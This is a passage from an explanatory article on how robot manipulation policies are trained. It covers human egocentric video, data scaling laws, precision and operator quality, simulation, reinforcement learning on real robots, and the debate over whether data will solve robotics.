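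Unscrewing bottles was harder. The robot had one robot demonstration and 100 human demonstrations for each of three bottles, and scored 0.55. In some failures, it lost its grip after removing the cap.

The experiment still shows that human recordings can replace most of the robot demonstrations for a new task, provided the model has already learned how human and robot movements correspond. In this case, four hours of teleoperation were enough to teach it that. But the robot's hands had nearly the same structure as a person's, and the robot worked at a table with its base fixed.

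Human video also helped the Unitree G1, a humanoid with shorter arms and less human-like, three-fingered hands. Human pretraining raised its success rate by over 30 percentage points on both tasks, putting a pen in a bin and moving plates to a rack. Here too, the middle stage of training included some recordings from the robot itself.

### Teaching a trained robot something new

Kareer and colleagues, most of them at Physical Intelligence, used human recordings late in training. They started with $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that had already been trained on a wide range of robot data, and added recordings of people doing something that data didn't cover. For each task, half of the new training mixture came from people and half from the most similar robot task.

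| Task | What only the human recordings showed | Human data | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen used for the test | 3 hours | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying the top of a dresser | The home used for the test | 3 hours | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 3 hours | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs into two cartons | Sorting by colour | 5 hours | 57% | 78% |

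The first two rows give the share of successful attempts, the third the share of objects put in the right place, and the fourth the share of eggs in the right carton. The paper describes the results as nearly doubling performance, which is true of the first two tasks but overstates the gain across all four, where the simple average rises from 42% to 66%.

In the egg task, the robot could pick up eggs and put them in cartons without human recordings, but placed them more or less at random. Five hours of recordings of people sorting eggs taught it a rule that no robot had demonstrated. In a 2026 version of the paper, Kareer and colleagues added a task with more complicated movements, in which the robot sorts tools into a toolbox and latches the lids. Human recordings raised the robot's progress score by 59 percentage points. The robot data already contained the individual movements, but not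 in that combination.

For the spice rack and the dresser, the human recordings came from the same home as the test, so the experiment doesn't show how the robot would do in a new home. Teaching a robot about one particular home this way could still be useful, because sending someone to a customer's kitchen with a head camera is much easier than sending a robot.

The researchers repeated the tests with models that had less varied robot pretraining. Human recordings did not help when the model had no robot pretraining, or when its pretraining covered only a quarter of the full variety of places and tasks. For the dresser, the recordings still did not help at half the variety, and may have made the robot slightly worse. The gains became substantial at three quarters and were largest when pretraining also included other kinds of robot.

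They explain this by looking at how the model represents its inputs. With no robot pretraining, its representations of human and robot recordings formed separate groups, which overlapped more as pretraining became more varied. A model that represents a hand and a gripper reaching for a jar in a similar way can apply what it learns about one to the other. The results fit this explanation but don't prove that the overlap caused the gains. More varied pretraining probably also meant more pretraining, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of variety and quantity.

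EgoScale got large gains from human video before its model had trained on any robot, which seems to contradict this, but the two projects used human video for different purposes. EgoScale's robot usually had 100 teleoperated demonstrations of the exact task, so the human video only had to make those demonstrations easier to learn from. Kareer and colleagues' robot had no demonstrations of what was new, so the model had to map the human recordings onto the robot's body without them. EgoScale came closest to this when it used a single robot demonstration, and its method also failed there without some earlier robot data.

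For egg sorting and the dresser, human recordings worked nearly as well as a comparable amount of data from the robot itself. For clearing a table, the robot's own data gave a score of 65%, while human data alone gave 25%. (The 63% listed in the table comes from the main test, which combined human recordings with related robot data.) About 7.5 hours of recordings from a different robot arm had a similar effect to the human recordings, helping with clearing the table but falling short of data from the robot itself.

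### GR00T 2

NVIDIA's earlier tests of human video were modest. *GR00T N1.5* reports that a humanoid succeeded with unfamiliar objects in 15% of attempts, and in 55% after training that included human video of those objects. NVIDIA has since used human video on a much larger scale. It pretrained GR00T N1.7, released in April 2026, on about 32,000 hours of robot demonstrations and egocentric video, plus about 8,000 hours of simulation.

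GR00T 2, which NVIDIA announced on 9 November 2026, used 403,000 hours of egocentric video, about 19 times as much as EgoScale. Like DreamZero, it predicts future video and robot movements together, so it can learn from a clip how a jar moves when a hand lifts it, even though the clip contains no robot commands.

As NVIDIA increased the amount of human video, average progress on 72 tasks with real robots rose from 50% to 70%, according to 易. The article doesn't say how much video produced either result, so we can't calculate how much each hour added. It also reports average progress, not how many tasks the robots completed. But it covers 72 tasks, compared with EgoScale's five, so the gain is less likely to depend on a few well-chosen examples.

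A separate test covered 50 tasks that the robot had never performed. The second column gives the average success rate.

| Robot demonstrations per task | Success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 5 | 95% |

Docca reports the first result differently, as 40 of the 50 tasks completed at least once. That is a much lower standard, because a robot that succeeds in one attempt out of ten will usually succeed at least once in 20 attempts.

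Five demonstrations of each task came to less than three minutes of robot data, and further training on them took about half an hour on one graphics card. At that rate, all 50 tasks would need no more than two and a half hours of recordings. The tasks must have been short for five attempts to fit into three minutes, so we can't assume that five demonstrations would be enough for a longer task such as emptying a dishwasher.

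GR00T 2 can also learn a task from people and then do it on a robot without any demonstrations of the task from that robot. After training on human demonstrations, a robot laid and wetted filter paper in a laboratory funnel with 65% success. Another assembled a toy truck with 60% success after training on demonstrations recorded with a handheld gripper. In both cases, the model still needed some general movement data from the robot to adapt to the robot's body.

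NVIDIA ran these tests itself, and they don't show how often the robots would fail over months in a factory. Foxconn, an electronics manufacturer, is now applying GR00T 2 to server assembly, and the developer Nexuni is testing it on laundry. Their results should provide more evidence about its reliability.

### The robot data that remains

The projects needed very different amounts of robot data before learning a new task, but much more similar amounts for the task itself.

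| Project | Human data | General robot data | Robot data for a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kareer and colleagues | 14 hours for the four original tasks | The broad mixture behind $\pi_{0.5}$ | None showing the new element, but recordings of a similar task |
| EgoScale, shirt folding | 20,854 hours, then 50 matched hours and 100 demonstrations of the task | 4 hours | 1 demonstration |
| GR00T 2 | 403,000 hours, plus 10,000 hours with handheld grippers | 23,500 hours | 0 to 5 demonstrations |

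Human video can replace many of the robot demonstrations that developers would otherwise record for each task. $\pi_0$'s task datasets ranged from 5 hours to over 100, whereas GR00T 2 needed a few minutes. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because some of $\pi_0$'s tasks took more than three minutes to perform once. Human video can also show a robot new rooms, objects and combinations of steps, which are expensive to cover when every recording needs a robot on site.

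Human video hasn't removed the need for general robot data. NVIDIA may not have needed all of GR00T 2's teleoperation, but the 72-task comparison can't show how much was necessary because it varied the amount of human video and not the amount of teleoperation. EgoScale's four hours suggest that much less can be enough for a robot with human-like hands working at a table. Kareer and colleagues' results suggest that a gripper that has to work in many homes needs a good deal more than four hours.

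Robot data includes information about force, which ALOHA captured through the positions of its leader arms. A person's fingers stop at the surface of a battery, so a robot following labels based on their positions would close only far enough to touch it. Gloves that record only finger positions have the same problem. A few robot demonstrations can correct this, which may be one reason the first five helped GR00T 2 so much.

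Human video also can't show a robot's own mistakes. A person may fumble a jar and catch it, but they won't approach it with a badly calibrated gripper or lose sight of it behind a robot arm. Corrections recorded on the robot cover these situations. NVIDIA's tests suggest that planning software can handle some of them too. GR00T 2 alone succeeded in 71% to 84% of attempts at assembling three kinds of toy. With a separate reasoning model to check progress and respond when a part fell, it succeeded in 97% or 98%.

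## Which hours of data help a robot most

NVIDIA's robots improved as the company added human video, but some hours of video are much more useful than others. A robot may learn a lot from the first hour recorded in a new kitchen and almost nothing from the hundredth. Researchers study these differences by fitting scaling laws, a method borrowed from work on language models.

### What a scaling law assumes

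A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's performance to its number of parameters or the amount of data or computing used to train it. Researchers might train the same model on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 hours of data, measure its error on recordings left out of training, and fit a curve to the results. If the curve fits well, they can estimate the error at 8,000 hours before paying for more data.

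For language models, the part of the formula that deals with data usually looks like this:

$$L = L_\infty + b\,D^{-\beta}$$

Here $L$ is the error in predicting unseen text, $D$ is the amount of training text, $L_\infty$ is the error that would remain with unlimited text, and $b$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. This is a power law, so each doubling of the data removes the same percentage of the error above $L_\infty$. If $\beta$ were 0.5, each doubling would remove 29% of that error.

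Developers use scaling laws to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data. *Physical AI* points out that these laws treat every unit of data as equally informative. Robot recordings are so repetitive that a large dataset behaves partly like a small one repeated. Even for language models, the benefit of repeating a text falls rapidly after about four passes.

A computing budget also leaves out the cost of collecting the data. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, whether the token came from an existing web page or a new recording of someone working. A calculation that counts only those operations can favour collecting thousands of extra hours of recordings even when a larger model would cost less.

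The laws also assume that a model with a lower prediction error is a better model. For robots this is often wrong.

### New places and new objects

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, separated the effect of data variety from that of volume. They used handheld grippers to record two tasks, pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its mat. In the main experiment, they aimed to record 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, each with its own bottle or mouse. They then trained policies on different numbers of places and different shares of the demonstrations. Testers scored each policy in eight new places with new objects. The project used over 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 robot runs.

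The gap between a policy's score and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects. With 32 pairs of a place and an object, the mouse policy scored 0.93 out of 1. The fitted law predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, though Lin and colleagues did not test this. Under that law, each doubling of the number of pairs closes about 30% of the remaining gap.

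More demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping:

| Pairs of a place and an object | Demonstrations at which performance levelled off |
|---|---|
| 8 | 400 |
| 16 | 800 |
| 32 | 1,600 |

In one test, performance levelled off at 50 demonstrations per pair of place and object. In a separate test with 16 places, it levelled off at 800 of about 6,400 demonstrations, so the other seven eighths added almost nothing. That was again 50 demonstrations per place, even though each place had four objects.

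The team then applied this to folding a towel and unplugging a charger, recording 50 demonstrations of each task in each of 32 places, with one object per place. Four people collected enough data for both tasks in an afternoon. In unfamiliar places, the policies folded the towel in 87.5% of attempts and unplugged the charger in 90%.

These were short tasks (the towel needed a single fold), and each policy learned only one of them. Each power law rests on six data points, too few to distinguish it from similar curves. The policies also depended heavily on a vision model pretrained on a large collection of images. Training that model from scratch reduced the score for pouring water from 0.90 to 0.03. So data from a few dozen kitchens may be enough to teach a robot to pour, but only if its vision model is pretrained.

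Later work mostly agrees that variety helps. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) reports that the developers of $\pi_{0.5}$ increased the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of training samples fixed. Performance in unfamiliar homes generally improved with more locations, and with 104 it came close to that of a model trained in the test homes. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) found the same in simulation with a cup-stacking task: 1,000 demonstrations were more useful when spread over more simulated scenes, from 10 up to 1,000, while adding demonstrations to a fixed set of scenes brought smaller and smaller gains. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) trained 76 policies on up to 16 objects and found that curves that level off fit the results better than a power law, so adding variety also has diminishing returns.

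*MolmoB0T* (2026) is the main exception. Its researchers trained a robot on 50,000 simulated demonstrations and found that spreading them over more environments made little difference, while adding demonstrations helped. The real-world tests took place in a single workroom, so they were a weak test of whether varied surroundings help. The paper suggests that the shapes of objects and the ways a robot touches them matter more than how a scene looks. *Physical AI* describes a study with a similar finding, that camera positions and the arrangement of objects mattered most. Using those two features to select relevant demonstrations from DROID raised real-world performance by up to 70%. A new location is probably useful mainly because it tends to bring new arrangements, objects and viewpoints.

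### GEN-0 and its successors

Generalist published the best-known scaling law from industry in November 2025. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes models pretrained on different portions of its 270,000 hours. The company then trained each of them on the same 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food, and fitted a power law:

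$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $D$ is the number of recorded movement sequences in pretraining, $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants, and $L$ is the error in predicting the next action in recordings of the task. The law therefore describes prediction error, not task success. Generalist also ran blind comparisons on real robots and found that more pretraining gave higher success rates, but it did not fit a law to those results.

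The value of extra hours also depended on model size. Models with a billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while those with six or seven billion continued to improve.

Generalist says that the quality and diversity of data matter more than volume. This fits the work of Lin and colleagues, but the company's published evidence is thin. Generalist compared eight pretraining datasets from three suppliers, and the resulting models' prediction errors differed by less than 5%. It didn't give the datasets' sizes, so the comparison can't show whether quality matters more than volume.

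GEN-1 followed in April 2026, with over half a million hours of data from devices that people wore while working. On three tasks, with about an hour of robot data for each, Generalist reported these success rates:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

This measures task success, and the step from no pretraining to GEN-0 is good evidence that the recordings helped. The step from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to interpret because Generalist roughly doubled the data but also improved the pretraining method, added reinforcement learning and changed how the model runs on the robot.

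Generalist's latest model, GEN-1.5, had been pretraining for over eight months by August 2026, and its prediction error was still falling. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports 59% success on ten short tasks when the model received one demonstration as part of its input. After ten small training updates on five minutes of data per task, success rose to 83%. The company writes that it can't yet see where the improvement will level off, but it changed the model's design several times during pretraining, so the trend doesn't measure the effect of data alone.

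### When prediction error misleads

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared prediction error with success in 930 attempts by a cheap robot arm to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations. For every kind, more demonstrations meant lower error and higher success. But the error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did.

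Error was a worse guide to success when comparing different kinds of policy. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, because the arm usually never left its resting position. Its training recordings began with a short wait before the operator moved, and the policy had presumably learned to wait. A test on recorded demonstrations can't reveal this failure, since the operator always moved eventually. When Cowling cut the wait from the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 5% to 49%. Cowling scored most of these policies over different lengths of movement, so their errors aren't strictly comparable. But two policies scored over the same length had almost equal errors, and one succeeded 38% of the time and the other 73%.

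This weakens several encouraging results. Xiaomi found that error in predicted actions kept falling up to 20,000 hours of gripper data, and *HumanScale* (2026) found the same for egocentric video between 100 and 5,000 hours. *UniWAM* (2026) reports that error and real-world success improved together from 250 to 5,000 hours, but Cowling also saw this for each kind of policy as he added demonstrations. *UniWAM* also found that adding human video began to help only once the dataset reached 1,000 hours, so an hour of human video was worth more to a developer that already had a lot of data.

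Success on a real robot doesn't always rise with more hours of data. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) pretrained policies on human video with two kinds of action label, then tested them on three tasks. Without human video, the robot succeeded 55% of the time.

| Human video | Success with estimated hand movements | Success with latent-action codes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 58% | 63% |
| 3,000 hours | 75% | 80% |
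| 5,000 hours | 55% | 85% |

Each figure comes from 60 attempts, so small differences could be chance, but the 30-point gap at 5,000 hours is too large for that. A poor training run may have contributed to the gap, since success on one task fell from 100% to 40% when the data with hand-movement labels grew from 3,000 to 5,000 hours. How a developer labels the same hours can evidently change their value a lot.

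### The cost of precision

Variety helps a robot cope with new kitchens. It does less for a robot that has to push the same connector into the same socket all day, where the difficulty lies in being accurate enough. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured how many demonstrations accuracy takes. In simulation, a robot arm learned to push a square peg into a hole with a clearance of between 4 and 10 millimetres. Scripted programs supplied the demonstrations. The researchers fitted this formula for the number $N$ needed to reach a given success rate:

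$$\log N = \frac{m}{P - c} + n$$

$P$ is the clearance, and $c$ is the finest clearance that the whole system could ever manage, which was 2.35 millimetres here. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but only base 2 produces possible success rates. With the published values of $m$ and $n$ for 50% success, the formula gives:

| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success |
|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 |
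| 7 mm | 710 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 |

Tightening the clearance from 10 to 7 millimetres takes less than twice as many demonstrations, but tightening it from 5 to 4 takes nearly four times as many. At 3 millimetres, which the researchers didn't test, the formula gives about 1.9 million. The exact numbers are uncertain because each amount of data had only one training run, and fitting each clearance separately gives different figures, about 350 demonstrations at 10 millimetres and 5,300 at 4. Both methods show a steep rise, which also appeared in a stacking task and a ball-rolling task.

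The limit $c$ depended on the equipment and the demonstrations. Without the wrist camera, it rose to 3.85 millimetres, so a clearance of 4 millimetres was almost unachievable with any amount of data. Changing the program that produced the demonstrations lowered it to 1.27 millimetres. The original program made two small corrections at the mouth of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 millimetres. The replacement went straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but the researchers kept only its successes, which were easier to copy. For fine assembly, a developer may therefore gain more from adding a wrist camera or making demonstrations easier to copy than from collecting thousands of extra recordings. Nobody has yet confirmed the formula on physical robots, where touch and friction could change it.

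### What a good operator is worth

Human operators also differ in technique. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, using existing recordings of four people teleoperating a simulated robot. The dataset's makers had labelled two of the operators "better" and two "worse". One task was to place a square nut on a rod.

With a 25-second time limit, a policy needed 1.55 times as many demonstrations from the worse operators as from the better ones to reach the same success rate (62 instead of 40). Most of this gap arose because the worse operators were slow, and policies trained on their recordings were slow too. When the researchers allowed 100 seconds, the ratio fell to 1.11. In a second task, moving a can between bins, it fell only from 1.88 to 1.61, so slowness didn't explain the whole gap there.

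Guo and colleagues convert this into pay. On the nut task, the worse operators took 1.93 times as long per demonstration, so matching the better operators' data took

$$1.55 \times 1.93 \approx 3$$

times as many hours of recording. If the better operators earned $30 an hour, the worse ones would be cheaper only below about $10. At the longer time limit, the break-even point rises to nearly half the better operators' pay. The calculation counts only recording time. A robot and a supervisor also cost money by the hour, which would make slow operators an even worse bargain.

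Mixing demonstrations from the two groups made them less useful. A half-and-half set needed about 55 demonstrations to match 40 from the better operators, 13% more than the 49 it would have needed if each demonstration had been as useful as in an unmixed set. With 100 demonstrations and the longer time limit, the mixed set did slightly worse than one made entirely by the worse operators. A likely reason is that fast and slow operators move differently in nearly the same situation, which gives the policy conflicting examples. Variety in places and objects, by contrast, usually helps a robot.

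Weaker recordings that a developer already has are still worth keeping, because adding them to better ones raised the success rate. The study covers four operators and two simulated tasks, so its pay ratios are more useful as an example of the method than as a guide to actual prices.

Developers can also judge recordings one at a time. *Physical AI* describes CUPID, a method that estimates how a policy's performance would change if a given demonstration were removed from the training data. In simulation, policies trained on the best-ranked third or less of the demonstrations matched leading results.

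### The value of one more hour

Even well-chosen hours lose value as a collection grows. Suppose the error falls by a fixed amount $B$ with each doubling of the data, as Zheng and colleagues found with human video. Then

$$L(D) = A - B \log_2 D$$

where $A$ is a constant, and the improvement from one more hour is approximately

$$\frac{B}{D \ln 2} \approx 1.44\,\frac{B}{D}$$

Because the number of hours already held, $D$, is in the denominator, a developer with 100 times as much data gets a hundredth as much from the next hour.

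Dyna's tests with human video give a sense of scale. The average gain of 11 percentage points per tenfold increase works out at 3.3 points per doubling. If that trend were exact, the next 1,000 hours would add:

| Hours already held | Gain from the next 1,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.46 points |
| 100,000 | 0.048 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0048 points |

Claims that robot data shows "no saturation" are compatible with this table. Researchers usually plot results on a logarithmic axis, where the step from 1,000 to 2,000 hours is as wide as the step from 500,000 to a million. A straight line on such a chart means each doubling helps as much as the one before, but it takes twice as many new hours.

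In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), robots' success rates rose as pretraining grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours of teleoperation, with no sign of levelling off. If each doubling of the data brought the same gain, repeating that improvement would take about 133,000 hours in total, or 113,000 more hours, compared with 17,000 more for the first improvement. The best model succeeded in only about 17% of attempts across 100 tasks, so there is still plenty of room to improve.

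Under a power law such as GEN-0's, the value of each additional hour falls even faster. Each doubling of the data cuts the remaining error by the same percentage, so each reduction is smaller than the last.

At a constant price per hour, each doubling of the data costs twice as much as the last. Prices have been falling, but they would have to halve with every doubling to keep the cost of an improvement constant. A developer with a million hours of people tidying kitchens therefore has good reason to pay more for an hour of something it lacks, such as electrical repair, than for another hour in a kitchen.

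The formulas measure error or success, though, not value to the customer, who may care most about the last few percentage points. A robot that packs phones correctly 62% of the time needs someone beside it all day. At 99%, one person could perhaps look after several robots, so even a very large and inefficient purchase of data could still pay for itself if it made that possible.

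## Training robots without new demonstrations

A developer that already has a million hours of recordings gains little from another thousand, so robots that could learn without any would be valuable. Legged robots already learn to walk without demonstrations, by trial and error in a simulator.

### Learning to walk in a simulator

Robots can learn without new demonstrations through reinforcement learning. A policy tries out movements, a program scores the results, and training makes the high-scoring movements more likely. *g1 rl locomotion training and simulation* (2026), a write-up on a personal website, describes training a walking policy for a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in about four hours on a single graphics card. The policy started from random settings, without a pre-written gait or any recordings of people.

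The usual procedure has four steps, given here with that project's figures where they apply:

1. A physics simulator runs many copies of the robot at once (4,096 in this case). Fifty times a second, the policy receives each robot's joint positions, motion-sensor readings and foot contacts, along with a command to move or turn, and sets targets for its 29 joints.
2. A program rewards each robot for following the command and subtracts points for falling over or moving jerkily.
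3. The simulator varies the physics from robot to robot, changing the floor's friction, the weight of the torso or the strength of the motors.
4. The developer copies the finished policy onto a real robot.

A common reward for walking speed is

$$r = e^{-(v - v^*)^2/0.25}$$

where $v$ is the robot's speed and $v^*$ is the speed in the command, both in metres a second. If the command is 1 metre a second, a robot walking at 0.8 earns 0.85 points per step and one standing still earns 0.02. The simulator always knows the robot's exact speed, so scoring costs almost nothing.

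The third step matters because no simulator matches reality exactly. Training looks for the policy with the highest total reward, averaged over random physical settings $\xi$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]$$

A policy that can walk on thousands of slightly wrong floors will probably cope with a real one too.

The G1 project ran for 685 million steps, which at 50 steps per simulated second is about 3,800 hours of practice. The 100 robots at the Shijingshan training centre would need nine or ten days to record that much teleoperation. Other simulators are faster. *The Four Catalysts*, an online survey of humanoid robotics, puts one at about 200,000 steps a second on a single data-centre chip. At the same 50 steps per simulated second, that would be more than an hour of simulated practice every real second.

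Training in simulation can still depend on human data. To make a humanoid move its whole body naturally, developers often train it to imitate motion capture, which is a recording of a person's movements. *Simulation and Human Mocap*, a technical primer, describes HOVER, an NVIDIA controller that can follow a person's head and hands, their whole body, or a joystick. It works on a real robot without further training. It can also make whole-body teleoperation easier, so simulation helps developers collect more demonstrations.

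### Why hands are harder to simulate

Goldberg accepts that simulation works well for walking, flying and backflips, but calls it "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects. Whether a grasp succeeds depends on tiny changes in the object's shape and on friction from microscopic features of its surface, which engineers can hardly measure, let alone model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

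Suppose a robot holds a 300-gram glass between two fingertips. To stop it slipping, each finger has to press with a force of at least

$$F = \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

where $mg$ is the weight of the glass and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. If $\mu$ is 0.5 in the simulator, 2.9 newtons is enough, and the robot may learn to press with 3.5. If $\mu$ is really 0.3, it needs 4.9 newtons and drops the glass. Varying the friction during training would teach the robot to press harder, perhaps with the 7.4 newtons it needs when $\mu$ is 0.2. That is fine for a glass but could squash a paper cup of the same weight. A walking robot can often afford to be cautious in this way, by lifting its feet a little higher or taking shorter steps.

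Cloth and liquids are also hard to simulate. A few dozen numbers can describe a humanoid's pose, but a shirt can bend anywhere and touch itself in hundreds of places. Simulators usually approximate the shirt as a mesh of points, and small errors in how the points stick or slide can produce a different fold. Water is difficult because it breaks up and merges as it pours.

Trial and error also needs some early success to learn from. A robot that kicks its legs at random will sometimes move forward a little and earn a reward, but one that moves its hands at random will almost never fold a shirt, so it gets no useful signal. The programmer can reward partial progress, but then has to define what a half-folded shirt looks like.

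Many developers use simulators to make demonstrations. A program with access to the exact position of every object can pick up a simulated mug thousands of times, and a policy can learn from those recordings by behaviour cloning, as MolmoB0T's did. Public collections of synthetic data now cover more than 10,000 hours and 200 tasks. Policies trained only on synthetic data can work on a real robot, at least under controlled conditions.

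Simulators can also multiply human demonstrations. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* cites a study in which researchers turned 10 real demonstrations per task into 1,000 simulated ones for a humanoid. Paxton doubts that this hundred-to-one ratio would hold indefinitely, so his estimate assumes ten to one. Even at the higher ratio, people still have to record the original demonstrations, and the simulated copies can't correct the simulator's errors in modeling friction.

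### Practising on real robots

A robot that practises on real objects learns from real physics, but unlike a simulated one, it can't run faster than real time or in 4,096 copies. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) gives the historical example of QT-Opt, which learned to grasp from over 580,000 real attempts. If each attempt took ten seconds, that would be about 1,600 hours of practice for a single skill.

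Physical Intelligence cut the amount of practice by starting with demonstrations. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^*_{0.6}$*, describe a VLA that the company first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks. For each task that they wanted the robot to master, they then followed this procedure:

1. Train the policy on demonstrations of the task.
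2. Let the robot attempt the task, and have a person label each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
3. Train a second model, the value function, to estimate from the camera images how many steps remain until the task is done.
4. Use those estimates to mark each recorded movement as good or bad, then train the policy on all the recordings with the mark as an extra input.
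5. Repeat from the second step if necessary.

When the robot works, the policy always receives the text "Advantage: positive", the mark for a good movement.

To decide which movements deserve it, the team compares how much progress the robot made with how much the value function expected. Leaving out some rescaling, the formula is

$$A = V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}} - N$$

where $N$ is the number of steps taken and $V$ is minus the number of steps that the value function expects to remain. Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and the estimate is 3,000 steps, or one minute. Fifty steps later the estimate is 2,900. Then $A = -2{,}900 + 3{,}000 - 50 = 50$, which means that the robot is a second ahead of schedule. If the shirt slips and the estimate rises to 3,400, $A$ is $-450$, a loss of nine seconds. The movement gets the positive mark if $A$ is above a threshold set for that task.

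This lets the robot learn from failures without copying them. The policy learns to associate a movement such as the slip with the negative mark, which it is never given when the robot is working. The team gives every human correction a positive mark, assuming the operator knew what to do. But Amin and colleagues found that corrections alone were not enough, because taking over disrupts the task and does little to make the robot faster.

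They tested the method on laundry, coffee and cardboard boxes:

| Task | What counted as success | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | One item taken from a basket, folded and stacked | 200 seconds |
| Varied laundry, measured on a button-up shirt | Shirt folded and stacked | 500 seconds |
| Double espresso | Every step from grinding to serving, with no spills or dropped parts | 200 seconds |
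| Packaging boxes | Flat cardboard folded into a box, labelled and stacked | 600 seconds |

On the button-up shirt and espresso tasks, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Much of the increase in successes per hour probably came from the robot working faster. At the same speed, exactly halving the failure rate doubles successes only if the robot initially failed two thirds of the time. A robot whose success rate rose from 80% to 90% would produce 12.5% more successes per hour at the same speed, and would have to work about 1.8 times as fast to double its output.

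The robot also ran longer than laboratory tests usually last. It made espresso for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

$\pi^*_{0.6}$ still depended on more demonstrations than $\pi_0$ had. Practice replaced the extra demonstrations that the company might otherwise have recorded to improve reliability, and it could make the robot faster than its teachers. People still had to label each attempt and put the shirts back in the basket afterward.

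Physical Intelligence has since reduced the amount of practice its robots need, announcing a method in March 2026 that makes a VLA faster at precise tasks with a few hours of data. It released its next general model, $\pi_{0.7}$, in April. Since October, selected customers have been able to upload data from their own robots and train the company's models on it, so even users of a ready-made policy may need to record data.

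### Robots that earn their keep

Goldberg wants robots to collect data while doing paid work. A robot good enough for customers to buy could record its movements all day at almost no extra cost. Since no general-purpose robot is good enough yet, he proposes building the first ones with "good old-fashioned engineering".

An engineered system divides a task among modules. One might find the parcels in a camera image, another choose where to grip, and a third calculate a path for the arm that avoids the walls. Engineers can test and replace each module separately. Some of the modules can be learned models.

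His main example is Ambi Robotics, whose parcel-sorting machines recorded 22 years of data in four years and sorted over 100 million parcels in that time. That is about 520 parcels per hour of recording, or one every seven seconds. The machines drop a parcel a few times an hour, and human operators then help. If "a few" means three, the machines drop about 0.6% of parcels.

Parcels vary widely, but the task and surroundings stay much the same, so engineers can get a robot working without planning for every situation. Ambi has used the data to improve its sorting and to develop machines that stack parcels, which Goldberg calls a very different skill. He also cites Waymo's robotaxis, where remote operators help in unfamiliar situations and the cars' recordings are used to improve related skills such as merging onto a highway.

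Truck unloading suits the same approach. The boxes differ in size and weight, and stacks can lean or collapse, but the robot always works in a trailer and moves boxes to a conveyor or pallet. A suction gripper can sense whether it is holding a box, so the robot can label many of its own successes and failures. Its recordings would also include action labels and the forces from real lifts.

How quickly robots accumulate data depends on the size of the fleet. Ambi collected 22 years of data in four years, which is equivalent to five or six robots running without a break. Collecting Goldberg's 100,000 years of data would take 10,000 robots running day and night for ten years.

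Paxton objects in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* that most working robots repeat one task in one kind of place. Factories had over four million robot arms in 2023, but he says they produce very little useful data. The scaling experiments support his objection, since extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping.

### Will data solve robotics?

Goldberg published his proposal alongside a debate in *Science Robotics* on whether data will solve robotics. He told The Robot Report that most roboticists still believe in physics, mathematics and explicit models of the robot's surroundings. A newer camp, he said, with many younger researchers and a lot of investors' money, believes that enough data will make those tools unnecessary.

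The data camp relies on history, especially as told in Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that use more computing power keep overtaking systems built on human expertise. In speech recognition and computer vision, researchers spent years designing modules that large trained models later replaced. The argument is quite strong for laundry, because nobody has written a good set of rules for handling a crumpled shirt, but a policy can learn to do it from recordings. Modules also pass on only what their designers thought important. If the vision module reports only a parcel's position and size, the gripping module receives no information that one corner looks wet.

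Goldberg accepts that trained models will eventually win, but he disagrees about the timing and doubts that investors and the public will wait. So the main question between the two sides is whether engineered robots can produce varied enough data before developers get it another way, such as from human video. The step from sorting parcels to stacking them is encouraging, but it is limited evidence of variety because both skills involve parcels.

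Results since the debate have favoured the data camp on dexterity. In September 2025, Goldberg said that no robot could pick up a wine glass or change a light bulb. According to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, Google DeepMind was reporting by July 2026 that a humanoid with five-fingered hands succeeded in 92% of attempts at unscrewing a bulb, 36% at screwing one in and 44% at tying a rubbish bag. The figures also support Goldberg's practical point, because a customer is unlikely to pay for a robot that fails to fit a bulb about two times out of three.

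### Language models at the controls

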